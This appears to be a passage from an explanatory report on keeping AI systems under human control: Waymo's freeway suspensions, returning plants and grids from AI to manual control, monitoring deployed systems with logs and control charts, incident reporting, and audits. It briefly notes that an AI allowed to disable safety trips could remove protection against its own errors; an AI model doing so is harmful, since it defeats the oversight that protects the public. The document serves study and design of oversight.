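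Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in other states, where the California DMV has no power. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the pause affected all five areas where the company had offered freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo's cars continued to operate on city streets. The DMV had gained the power to impose limits like this in April 2026, when *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) announced that the agency could restrict a fleet's size, location and speed, or the weather in which it operates.

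A narrower restriction is easier for a regulator to use than a complete ban because it stops the dangerous activity without ending the whole service. But even this one came six days after the cars entered the closure, too late to protect anyone working there that day.

This was the second halt of the year. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after its cars drove into construction zones. In June, it filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen such incidents. By late July, the cars were returning to freeways (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). The November incidents came after both the company's corrections and earlier DMV restrictions, so the first halt had ended before the problem was fixed.

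Deciding when to restart is as important as deciding when to stop. Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo notes that its cars have a much lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers, but an average over all its driving can't establish that workers in a closed lane are safe. Potter reported on 18 November that the DMV had given no timeline, and news outlets had not reported an end to the restriction by early December.

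### What the law requires

California has detailed rules for emergency orders, while the United Nations and British rules deal more fully with the person in the driver's seat.

| Rules | Main override duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | The driver can take back control, and the car stops itself if the driver doesn't respond to a request | In force since January 2021 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A driver gets time to take over, and a licensed operator handles problems on journeys without one | Passed in May 2024, with the full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
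| California's emergency-response rules | Officials can reach a human within 30 seconds and redirect a fleet within two minutes | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| California's SB 1246 | Companies give more support when a car obstructs responders | Operator duties start in 2028 |

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane, mainly on motorways, and now allows them to operate at up to 130 km/h. Countries that apply it, including EU members, use it when approving new vehicles. The driver can override the system by steering or braking. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car, though it can act sooner after a severe failure.

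Ten seconds is well above the 2.7-second average in the takeover experiments, but below the slowest times. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in that time, so it must keep driving safely throughout. The regulation also lets the system weaken or suppress a driver's input if that input would cause an imminent collision. This is sensible because drivers sometimes grab the wheel in a panic, but it means that the driver cannot always override the system.

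Regulation No. 157 is written for vehicles with someone in the driver's seat, so it does not cover robotaxis. The UN's vehicle forum had scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation that would include driverless vehicles.

The British Act covers both arrangements. It calls a person who must be ready to take over the "user-in-charge" and generally protects them from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If the car issues a "transition demand", the user has a set period to take control. The protection ends when that period does, even if the user has not responded, but the car must still be able to handle that safely. The user can therefore become legally responsible for failing to take over, but the company can't rely on the user to prevent a crash.

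The Act makes a licensed operator responsible for detecting and responding to problems on journeys without a user-in-charge. The government planned to permit some pilot passenger services from spring 2026, before the full scheme begins.

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in March that he had asked the road safety regulator to investigate and was preparing a bill on agents' locations, qualifications and delays. In California, the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* described SB 1246 as requiring "remote drivers" to be based in the United States and hold a US licence. The DMV's rules treat remote drivers and remote assistants as separate roles. If SB 1246 does the same, this requirement will not cover Waymo's overseas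 agents, because they give advice and do not drive.

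## Returning a grid or plant to manual control

The people who run a water plant or power grid usually have to keep it working while they take control away from the software, because a town has no other water supply. Overriding an AI system there mostly means handing its job to simpler automation or to a person. A regulator can take a robotaxi fleet off the freeway without replacing it, because passengers can find another way home.

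### Three layers of control

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes three kinds of system that protect a hazardous plant. In ordinary control, a controller compares a measurement with a target, called a set point, and adjusts a valve or pump to close the gap. Alarms warn an operator that the process is leaving its normal range. A safety system detects a dangerous condition and moves the plant to a safe state without waiting for an operator. Engineers call this a trip. In a water plant, the controller might hold chlorine at 1 milligram per litre, an alarm might sound at 2, and the safety system might shut off the dosing pump at 4.

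Engineers assume that each layer will sometimes fail. HSE's *Control systems* allows them to claim no better than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system, or about one every 11 years. It assumes that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action one time in 10, or one time in 100 at best. If a company claims that an alarm and its operator cut a risk by more than a factor of 10, it must manage the two together as a safety system, according to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*.

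These figures show why the safety system should be independent of the AI. Suppose the operator fails one time in 10 and the safety system one time in 100. If they fail independently, an accident happens about once every 11,400 years (11.4 × 10 × 100). But suppose one in ten control failures also disables the alarm and the trip, perhaps because all three read the same broken sensor. An accident then happens about once every 113 years, roughly 100 times as often.

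An AI controller should therefore not share its sensors, power supply or network with the safety system, or be able to change the safety system's settings. A second copy of the AI would help little as a check if both copies make the same mistakes. HSE gives a similar warning about identical processors that monitor each other.

HSE also expects evidence for any claimed failure rate, such as operating experience in a similar application, and a newly trained model has little of it. In its guidance, HSE calls direct control by a learning system "novel" and asks for an assessment of the risks. Parts of the guidance are decades old, but a plant that installs a new model still faces this shortage of evidence.

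Plant engineers also use "override" to mean disabling a trip, for example so that equipment can run during maintenance. HSE expects plants to authorise, record and review each override. An AI system with permission to disable trips could remove the protection against its own errors.

### Where the AI sits

| The AI's position | What it does | How an operator overrides it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
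| Adviser | Recommends an action, such as servicing a pump | Ignores the recommendation | The operator approves bad advice without checking it |
| Set-point adjuster | Changes targets within fixed limits, while ordinary controllers move the equipment | Enters a different target or locks the AI out | A target is within the limits but wrong for the conditions |
| Direct controller | Moves valves, pumps or generators itself | Switches to conventional automation or takes over by hand | Harm occurs before anyone is ready to take over |

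An AI that only adjusts set points is the easiest to remove, because the ordinary controllers keep working with the last target or a safer one. If the AI controls the equipment directly, something else has to be ready to replace it.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance notes that plants typically use predictive models close to the equipment and large language models in business systems. It advises plants to limit AI's active control without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It also says that large language models "almost certainly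 should not be used to make safety decisions".

### Google's cooling system

Google's data centres, where computers need constant cooling, provide an early example of direct control by AI. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google developed with its AI company DeepMind. In 2016, the AI only recommended changes. Operators found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, so Google let the AI make the changes itself.

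The system worked in a five-minute cycle:

1. The AI collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The AI rejected actions in which it had low confidence and those that broke limits set by the operators.
4. It sent the best remaining actions to the data centre, where a local control system checked them against its own limits before carrying them out.

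Operators' commands took priority over the AI's, and operators could leave AI mode at any time, which returned the cooling to conventional rules. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system automatically switched to a neutral state, smoothing the transfer to prevent sudden changes.

Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have used, giving up some energy savings for safety. The gain in cooling efficiency still grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months.

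This was a sensible design, but the evidence for its safety is thin. Gamble and Gao described their own companies' system after only months of use, and they did not report how often it fell back to conventional rules or how well those transfers went. The two sets of limits could stop an extreme command but not a poor choice within them. Google could also move computing work to another site in an emergency, which a town can't easily do with its water supply.

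CISA reports that vendors increasingly build AI into the devices that utilities buy, including models that predict changes in a grid's frequency. It advises buyers to negotiate the right to decide when to disable these features. Without that right, a utility could be unable to remove the AI from equipment it owns.

### Why switching off can be dangerous

Operators need separate controls for turning off the AI and turning off the plant. If the only stop button shuts down both, an operator who suspects the software may hesitate to press it.

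HSE distinguishes passive safety measures, such as cutting the power, from active ones, such as emergency cooling. Passive measures can work when everything else has failed, while active ones need a continued supply of electricity, water or other resources. A plant can need active measures even after it shuts down, as happened at Three Mile Island. Shutting off a chlorine pump prevents an overdose, but if water keeps flowing, the town will soon receive undisinfected water.

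In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) recommends that an automated plant shut down automatically where stopping is simple and cheap. A process that must continue has to be stabilised instead, and people can do that only if they have enough time. Bainbridge concludes that the response must be automatic when a failure develops within seconds, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

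### A handover, step by step

Someone or something first has to detect that the AI should give up control. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance at which a plant returns to non-AI systems. The need to switch can be hard to detect because good automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks, a controller can speed up the pump and keep the pressure normal until the pump can go no faster. Operators would notice the leak sooner if an alarm also covered unusual pump speeds.

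The system then either freezes its outputs or ramps them. Freezing holds every valve and pump at its last setting, which gives people time to think if the plant is steady, but a tank that is filling will keep filling. Ramping gradually moves the equipment to conservative settings chosen in advance, which is better when the last setting caused the problem. The change is gradual because moving everything at once could send a pressure surge through the pipes.

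Control must also pass from one system to another without a jolt, which engineers call bumpless transfer. The term usually means that the controller's output does not change when an operator switches from automatic to manual, according to ISA Interchange, a blog for automation engineers. A valve that was 60% open stays 60% open until the operator moves it.

Switching back needs more care, because the controller's internal calculation may have drifted while a person was in charge. A simple controller works like this:

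output = *K* × error + accumulated correction

If an operator has left a valve at 60% but the controller's own calculation has drifted to 35%, reconnecting the controller would suddenly close the valve by 25 percentage points. *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, a set of course notes, describes a remedy called tracking, in which the controller keeps matching its output to the manual setting. The output is the sum of an accumulated correction and *K* × error, where the error is the gap between the set point and the measurement, and *K* sets how strongly the controller reacts to it. If *K* × error is 5, the controller sets the accumulated correction to 55, so its first automatic output is 60. An AI controller likewise needs to start from the equipment's actual settings, not the ones it last requested.

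Next, the operators confirm which equipment they now control, whether each valve is in the position shown on the screen, and whether the instruments agree. CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses. These checks take time. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from an AI in an emergency doesn't have that time.

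Until then, people can't run the plant by hand with much confidence. A large plant may have too many controls for its staff to adjust individually, so conventional automation is often a better first fallback than full manual control. The plant still needs enough people on shift to handle what the automation cannot.

### Authority without awareness

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It involved no AI, but it shows that operators can have the authority to intervene without knowing they need to. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how it began in the Ohio control room of the utility FirstEnergy.

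| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalled |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility, AEP, called about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it |
| 14:54 | A backup server failed; technical staff received an automatic page but did not tell the operators |
| 15:05 to 15:41 | Three major lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected |
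| 15:42 | An operator told technical staff that nothing seemed to be updating |
| 16:05:57 | A fourth major line disconnected, setting off the wider blackout |

The operators took the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy. When callers reported trouble, they trusted their screens and assumed the problem was on someone else's system. Most of FirstEnergy's monitoring software was still collecting accurate data, so the operators could have checked the lines manually if they had known that the alarms had failed. But the software had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system, even though Bainbridge had asked twenty years earlier who would notice such a failure.

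FirstEnergy's dispatchers had the authority and the responsibility to disconnect customers to save the rest of the grid. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded from computer models that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have averted the blackout. That was about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts the blackout affected.

It is less clear that the operators could have done it in time. They began to recognise an emergency only at about 15:45, some 20 minutes before the fourth line failed. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for shedding demand and few breakers that it could use for this remotely, so although the operators had the authority to cut that much, they might have had to send people to substations to do it.

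Events that same afternoon show why people hesitate to switch off a faulty system. After 15:42, technical staff and operators discussed restarting the whole monitoring system but decided against it, because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information during the restart. A restart early the next morning fixed the alarms.

### Losing the skill to take over

An operator who sees the problem and has working controls may still be out of practice. Bainbridge explains that experienced operators change a process smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones overcorrect and make it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching automation may control the plant like a beginner. Emergencies make this worse because they require more skill than usual.

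Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. Today's AI could cause a similar loss, with staff forgetting how to supervise the conventional automation that is supposed to be their fallback.

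Watching an automated system run a grid or plant is poor practice for controlling it manually. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay alert for more than about half an hour when watching a display where little happens. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or providing simulators if that is impractical. An hour of manual control in an eight-hour shift would give up about an eighth of whatever the AI saves, assuming that people run the plant no better than they did before the AI was installed. Simulators avoid that loss and can include dangerous faults, but only faults that somebody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies,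 since operators who have learned only to follow procedures will struggle when no procedure fits.

The evidence for drills in this setting is suggestive. Bainbridge draws on studies in which simple exercises taught people to recognise some faults but did not prepare them for unfamiliar ones. FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job and had no simulator training for emergencies. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force listed infrequent emergency training among the reasons the operators did not share warning signs. One blackout can't show how much more training would have helped, and none of this evidence shows how often a plant should hold drills. Regular practice is still easy to justify, because without it operators would first try a manual handover in an emergency.

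### Voluntary guidance and Montana's law

CISA lists skill loss among the risks of AI and advises plants to keep their staff able to work without it. It also recommends that plants add AI failures to their emergency plans, including how to bypass or replace the system, and log the AI's actions under a separate identity so that investigators can tell them from a person's. The advice is good but voluntary, and each plant has to choose its own thresholds for abandoning the AI.

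As introduced in January 2025, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required a way to take control back from AI in critical infrastructure. Lawmakers removed that duty before the governor signed the bill, and the final text, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), requires much less. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) dates the signing to 16 April and still lists the bill under a title that mentions "requiring shutdowns".

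| | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control from the AI | The deployer must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No such duty |
| Effects of a shutdown | The deployer must consider disruption to infrastructure, as appropriate | No such duty |
| Risk management policy | Must include a fallback for running without the AI, with annual review and testing | Must be "reasonable" and consider a recognised AI risk framework |

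Under the enacted law, the deployer writes the policy after deploying the system. The law sets no deadline, does not require the deployer to show the policy to anyone, and accepts a plan prepared under federal requirements in place of the policy. A court might sensibly decide that a policy with no way to disconnect the AI is not "reasonable", but utilities can't be sure of that in advance.

Much of the AI in a plant may fall outside the law. The law covers systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but it does not define that term, so it is unclear whether speeding up a pump would qualify. The law also exempts systems intended for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, much as the EU's filter does.

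The rest of the Act could make a future shutdown rule harder to defend. It protects a "right to compute", under which state and local restrictions on using computing resources for lawful purposes must be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI and return infrastructure to human control as one such interest. The Montana Legislature replaced it with an interest in ensuring that a facility develops a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could still require an off switch, but the state would have to argue that shutdown is a compelling interest even though lawmakers removed it from the bill.

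## Watching systems while they run

A judge or operator sees one case, or one screen, at a time. Some faults appear only across hundreds of cases, so someone also has to monitor the system as a whole. Monitoring has five steps: record what the system does, compare the records with what is normal, alert someone to any difference, investigate the cause, and act on it. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's software was still recording accurate data, but the alert step failed.

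The last step includes checking that the correction worked. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 to stop them from illegally passing school buses. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that federal regulators were still investigating in November 2026 whether the software fix had worked, because reports of violations had continued.

### What a later investigator needs

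To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs six things. The table uses a bail score as the example.

| Record | For a bail score | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The age, charges and convictions that went into the formula | Whether the data or the formula was wrong |
| Model version | The formula and the local framework in use that day | Whether an update caused the fault |
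| Output | The scores, the violence flag and the recommendation | What advice the system gave |
| What the human saw | The page in front of the judge, including any warnings | Whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation or an officer's replacement |
| What the human did | The decision and any written reason | Whether the judge followed or overruled the output |
| When | The time of each step | Whether the judge saw the score before deciding |

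The log should hold a copy of the input, not a link to a live database. If a clerk later corrects a defendant's criminal record, the link will show the corrected version and hide the error. Auditors can test the log by running the stored input through the stored version of the model. If the result differs from the logged output, the log is incomplete or wrong.

The human can see something different from the data the system had. In the Austin school bus case, an investigator would want the image that reached the agent in Michigan, since the car's own recording may have been sharper. The clocks on the recording equipment also have to agree. Investigators of the 2003 blackout had to line up records from equipment whose clocks did not match, and their task force recommended time-synchronised recorders.

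A robotaxi produces far more data than a bail-scoring tool, so its operator may keep full recordings only around events such as hard braking. A car that passes a stopped school bus without braking hard would not trigger that rule. What the operator saves therefore limits which errors anyone can investigate later.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article doesn't specify most of what they must contain. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified a match. The provider of a bail-scoring system could therefore argue that it need not log what the judge saw.

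Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is too short for a score that predicts reoffending over two years, because a court that deleted its logs at the minimum would no longer have them when the outcomes were known.

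Logs may also go unread. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into 87 requirements and finds that only a minority directly address risks specific to AI, while most call for a process or a document.

### What shows at once and what takes years

An organisation can watch several signals from the first day:

| Signal | What a change might mean | What it can miss |
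|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A database has stopped supplying some records | Wrong values that look normal |
| Distribution of scores | The population or the formula has changed | Scores that look the same but predict less well |
| Override rate | Staff have lost trust in the system, or stopped checking it | Whether the overrides are right |
| Delays | The network is failing or staff have too much work | Fast wrong answers |
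| Limit breaches | Equipment is leaving its safe range | Bad choices within the limits |

If the override rate falls from 15% to 2%, the system may have improved, or the overseers may have given up challenging it. Planting errors to see whether overseers catch them can help distinguish the two.

None of these signals shows whether a reoffending score is accurate. If a court adopts a new version in January 2027, two-year outcomes for the first month's cases will not be complete until early 2029. By then, the court will have either used that version for two years or replaced it.

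The court can look for earlier signs by comparing each group with previous groups after the same amount of time. Suppose 8% of people with a low score used to be arrested again within 90 days. If the figure rises to 12%, the court has reason to investigate without waiting two years. But people who reoffend quickly may differ from those who reoffend later, so a normal figure at 90 days does not prove that the two-year predictions are still accurate.

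Arrests also depend on where police look. *Rights-Based AI in Cyber–Physical Systems* (Niazi, Hassani and Lee, 2026) describes how closer surveillance produces more recorded incidents, which can then feed back into a predictive model. A rise in early arrests could therefore come from a police campaign. Missed court dates are a useful second measure for bail scores because they usually happen sooner and depend less on policing. Neither measure covers people who stayed in jail.

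Vehicles and plants give faster feedback, since a crash or a loss of pressure is usually obvious within seconds or minutes. But some of their failures are hard to notice. A chlorine sensor stuck at a normal reading never breaches a limit, so the plant should also check for readings that vary too little.

### Drift and a control chart

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or performance that makes earlier test results unreliable. Niazi and colleagues argue that it causes "yesterday's assurance to decay" unless someone keeps renewing the evidence. One way to detect drift is a control chart, which factories have used since the 1920s. It plots a measure over time and marks the range within which that measure would normally vary by chance.

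Suppose a court scores 400 people a week, and 20% of them normally receive a 5 or 6 for the risk of a new arrest. The weekly share varies by chance, with a standard deviation of:

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02

Here *p* is the normal share and *n* is the number of people. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the normal value, which gives 14% and 26%. If nothing has changed, a normally distributed measure falls outside these limits in 0.27% of checks, or about once in 370.

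If a software update stops old convictions from reaching the formula and the true share drops to 12%, the chart has a nearly 90% chance of showing the drop in the first week. If the fault affects only some police districts and the share drops to 17%, the chance is about 5% each week. The court would then wait about 20 weeks on average, and score some 8,000 people, before the chart showed the drop.

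A cumulative sum chart finds small, lasting changes sooner because it adds them up:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + *z* − 0.5)

In this formula, *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the week's share is below normal. A common rule is to raise an alert when the total passes 5. At a share of 17%, *z* averages 1.5, so the total grows by about 1 a week and triggers an alert after about six weeks. A second total tracks increases in the same way. For a normally distributed measure, the pair gives a false alarm about once in 465 checks, so the faster detection does not bring more false alarms. The simple chart is still faster for large, sudden changes, and a court could run both.

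An alert shows a difference but not its cause. The share of high scores might have fallen because police arrested fewer people with long records. To find out, an investigator could recalculate a sample of scores from the original court files.

Some drift would not appear on this chart. If a county starts sending text reminders and fewer people miss court, the inputs and scores may stay the same, but a score of 6 would now overstate the risk. That change would be visible only in the outcomes.

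### Too many alarms

A single chart rarely gives a false alarm, but organisations seldom watch a single measure. If they check 200 measures daily at three standard deviations, and the measures are normally distributed, they should expect:

200 × 0.0027 = 0.54 false alarms a day

That is about 197 false alerts a year. If the system also has four real faults a year and each raises one alert, about 98% of the alerts are false. People who investigate them may reasonably start to expect every alert to be false, and then miss the four real ones. Measures that take extreme values more often than they would under a normal distribution would produce even more false alerts.

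A court analyst could cope with one false alarm every other day. A control room that checked the same 200 measures every minute would get 0.54 a minute, or nearly 780 a day. EEMUA 191, a widely used guide from an association of industrial equipment users, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation as very likely to be acceptable, and one every two minutes as likely to be over-demanding. The false alarms alone would therefore overload an operator.

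Real emergencies set off many more alarms. HSE reports that two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in about 11 minutes before an explosion there in 1994. That is one every two or three seconds. Under EEMUA's guide, up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes of a major upset is manageable, and more than 100 is excessive.

Widening the limits reduces false alarms but delays real ones. At four standard deviations, the 200 daily measures would give one false alarm about every 79 days. But if a measure shifted by two standard deviations, the average wait for an alert would rise from about 6 checks to about 44. A better first step is to send each alert to someone who can use it. Control room operators need alarms that require immediate action, while analysts can review signs of slow drift the next morning.

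### Reporting serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the duty does not cover police data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The exception is understandable, but it could leave the provider of a policing tool without the records that would show its errors.

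Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

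artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to the AI, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The general limit is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, where suspicion of a link is enough, and two days for a disruption of infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

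Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Wrongful detentions will probably produce few reports, because they rarely come to light. An unlawful pattern, such as higher scores for one ethnic group, might count as a breach of fundamental rights, but someone would first have to look for it.

The European Parliament and Council postponed the duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 until at least December 2027, but not those in Articles 72 and 73, which have formally applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats Articles 72 and 73 as applicable to AI covered by the product laws in Section A of Annex I. But Parliament and Council also postponed the rule that defines high-risk systems. A provider could argue that until this rule applies, there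 are no high-risk systems to monitor or report on, and the wording supports that argument considerably.

The practical guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission opened a consultation on its draft guidance for Article 73 in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It planned for the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. Guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template, is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

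### Crash reports in the United States

Articles 72 and 73 do not apply to robotaxis in the EU, because vehicle law is in Section B. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order's third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA decided to keep that version for now, though it plans to turn the order into a regulation.

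The order requires 106 named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads if the automation was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed control to a human just beforehand.

For driverless systems, a company must report a crash within five days if someone died or was taken to hospital, an airbag went off, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or a vehicle needed a tow. Reports of less serious crashes with property damage are due by the 15th of the following month. These include crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, and those with less damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

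The reporting period starts when the company receives notice of a crash from any source, even an unverified allegation in the press. Although some early reports will be incomplete or wrong, this is a better trigger than the AI Act's causal link, which lets a provider delay reporting while it debates the cause.

NHTSA faces a form of alarm overload. It expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, or 26 a day, including those on ordinary cars with driver assistance. The 2025 amendment dropped the requirement to report many minor crashes so that the agency could concentrate on severe ones. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised one of the cuts, which ended reporting of driver-assistance crashes that had qualified only because the car needed a tow.

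The order also omits near misses, because only a physical impact counts as a crash. If a robotaxi illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, the company doesn't have to report it under the order, even though a regulator would want that warning before a child is hurt. NHTSA rejected a proposal to add near misses because of the burden on companies. It relies instead on complaints and media reports, which are more likely to miss incidents with few witnesses, such as those on an empty street at night.

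### Who sees the data and what stops the system

The public can download the American crash reports, which NHTSA updates monthly. Companies can ask to keep confidential three fields that an outside researcher needs to work out why a crash happened: the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the narrative of the crash.

The reports also cannot show which company is safest. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that companies do not have to report their mileage, and that those with better data links may report more crashes because they learn of more. A planned rule in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda would have NHTSA identify measures for predicting and tracking the safety of automated driving.

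Under the AI Act, incident reports go to national authorities, which notify the Commission. If an incident involves fundamental rights, the national authorities must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights. Those bodies can request documents through the national authorities. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the reports, so a defendant's lawyer might never learn that a score had caused problems in another court.

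Neither regime sets a number of incidents that automatically stops a system. In the EU, a national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of a report, and the deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. An American crash report can lead to an investigation and a recall, but it does not by itself take a fleet off the road. A California state regulator decided to bar Waymo from freeways over specific incidents.

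Organisations can decide in advance what will trigger a warning or make them stop using a system, while nobody is under pressure to keep it running. A court might tell its judges about any unexplained alert that lasts a week, and stop using a score as soon as recalculated results don't match the logged ones. A water company could return to conventional automation if it lost the AI's logs, because it could no longer tell what the AI was doing.

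### Watching the staff

A log of what a reviewer saw and did can reveal that they approve each case in four seconds, but a manager could also use it to punish a careful reviewer for being slow. Staff who expect that may hurry, or leave a case open on the screen to look thorough, and either habit would make the log less reliable. In the EU, software that uses AI to monitor and evaluate workers can itself be a high-risk system.

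When the overseers are judges, pressure over their statistics could also threaten their independence. In 2019, France made it a crime to reuse judges' identities from published decisions to analyse or predict their professional behaviour. A court could use pooled figures for routine monitoring and consult named logs only to investigate specific incidents. Pooling protects individuals, but it can hide an overseer who misses far more errors than the rest.

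### Errors present from the first day

Control charts compare a system with its own past. If a formula has used the wrong weight for a conviction since its launch, the normal range includes the error, and every later week will look normal. A fault in OxRec, a tool for predicting reoffending, went unnoticed from 2018. Checking more often against the same baseline would not reveal such a fault. Someone has to compare the system with an independent standard, such as the published formula, a recalculation from the original records, or what happened to the people it scored.

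## What an external auditor examines, and with what access

An organisation that checks its own system can repeat the mistakes it made when building or buying the system. An external auditor may catch them, but that depends on what the audit covers, which criteria it uses and how much the organisation lets the auditor see.

### An audit in seven steps

Suppose a water company uses AI to set the chlorine dose in a town's supply and hires an outside auditor. In this invented case, the audit has seven steps:

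1. Scope: The auditor and the company agree which software version, plants, shifts and staff the audit will cover.
2. Criteria: They write down what counts as a pass. For example, operators might have to notice at least 90% of serious dosing faults within 15 minutes.
3. Evidence: The auditor collects documents, logs and interviews, and checks where they came from.
4. Tests: The auditor feeds false sensor readings into a simulator and watches what the software and the operators do.
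5. Findings: The auditor compares each result with its criterion.
6. Opinion: The auditor decides whether the findings together justify a pass, and states what the audit left out.
7. Follow-up: The company corrects the faults, the auditor tests the corrections, and they agree which later changes will require a new audit.

A narrow scope can make a bad system look good. If the company limits the audit to the day shift, the auditor will never meet the operator who works alone at 3 a.m. An honest auditor would disclose this limit in the written opinion, but a customer who sees only the certificate might not find out.

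The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out a similar order for outside assessment in the EU. A provider applies to a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another body, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one. The notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documents. If the provider's own tests are unsatisfactory, the body must carry out adequate tests itself. It then issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons, and it returns for periodic audits. If the training data fail the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before reapplying.

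### Management system, model and system in use

Auditors can examine three different things, and passing one audit does not guarantee passing the others.

| What the auditor examines | Main question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | Does the organisation have sound procedures and follow them? | Policies, risk registers, training records |
| Model | How often is the output wrong, and for whom? | Test data, error rates, code |
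| System in use | Do the software and its overseers together prevent harm? | Planted errors, override logs, observed shifts |

The water company could pass the first audit and fail the third. Its risk register lists faulty sensors, it has trained every operator, and its manual explains how to switch off the AI. The auditor confirms all this and finds no gaps. The model also chooses a suitable dose in 99% of the hours in past records.

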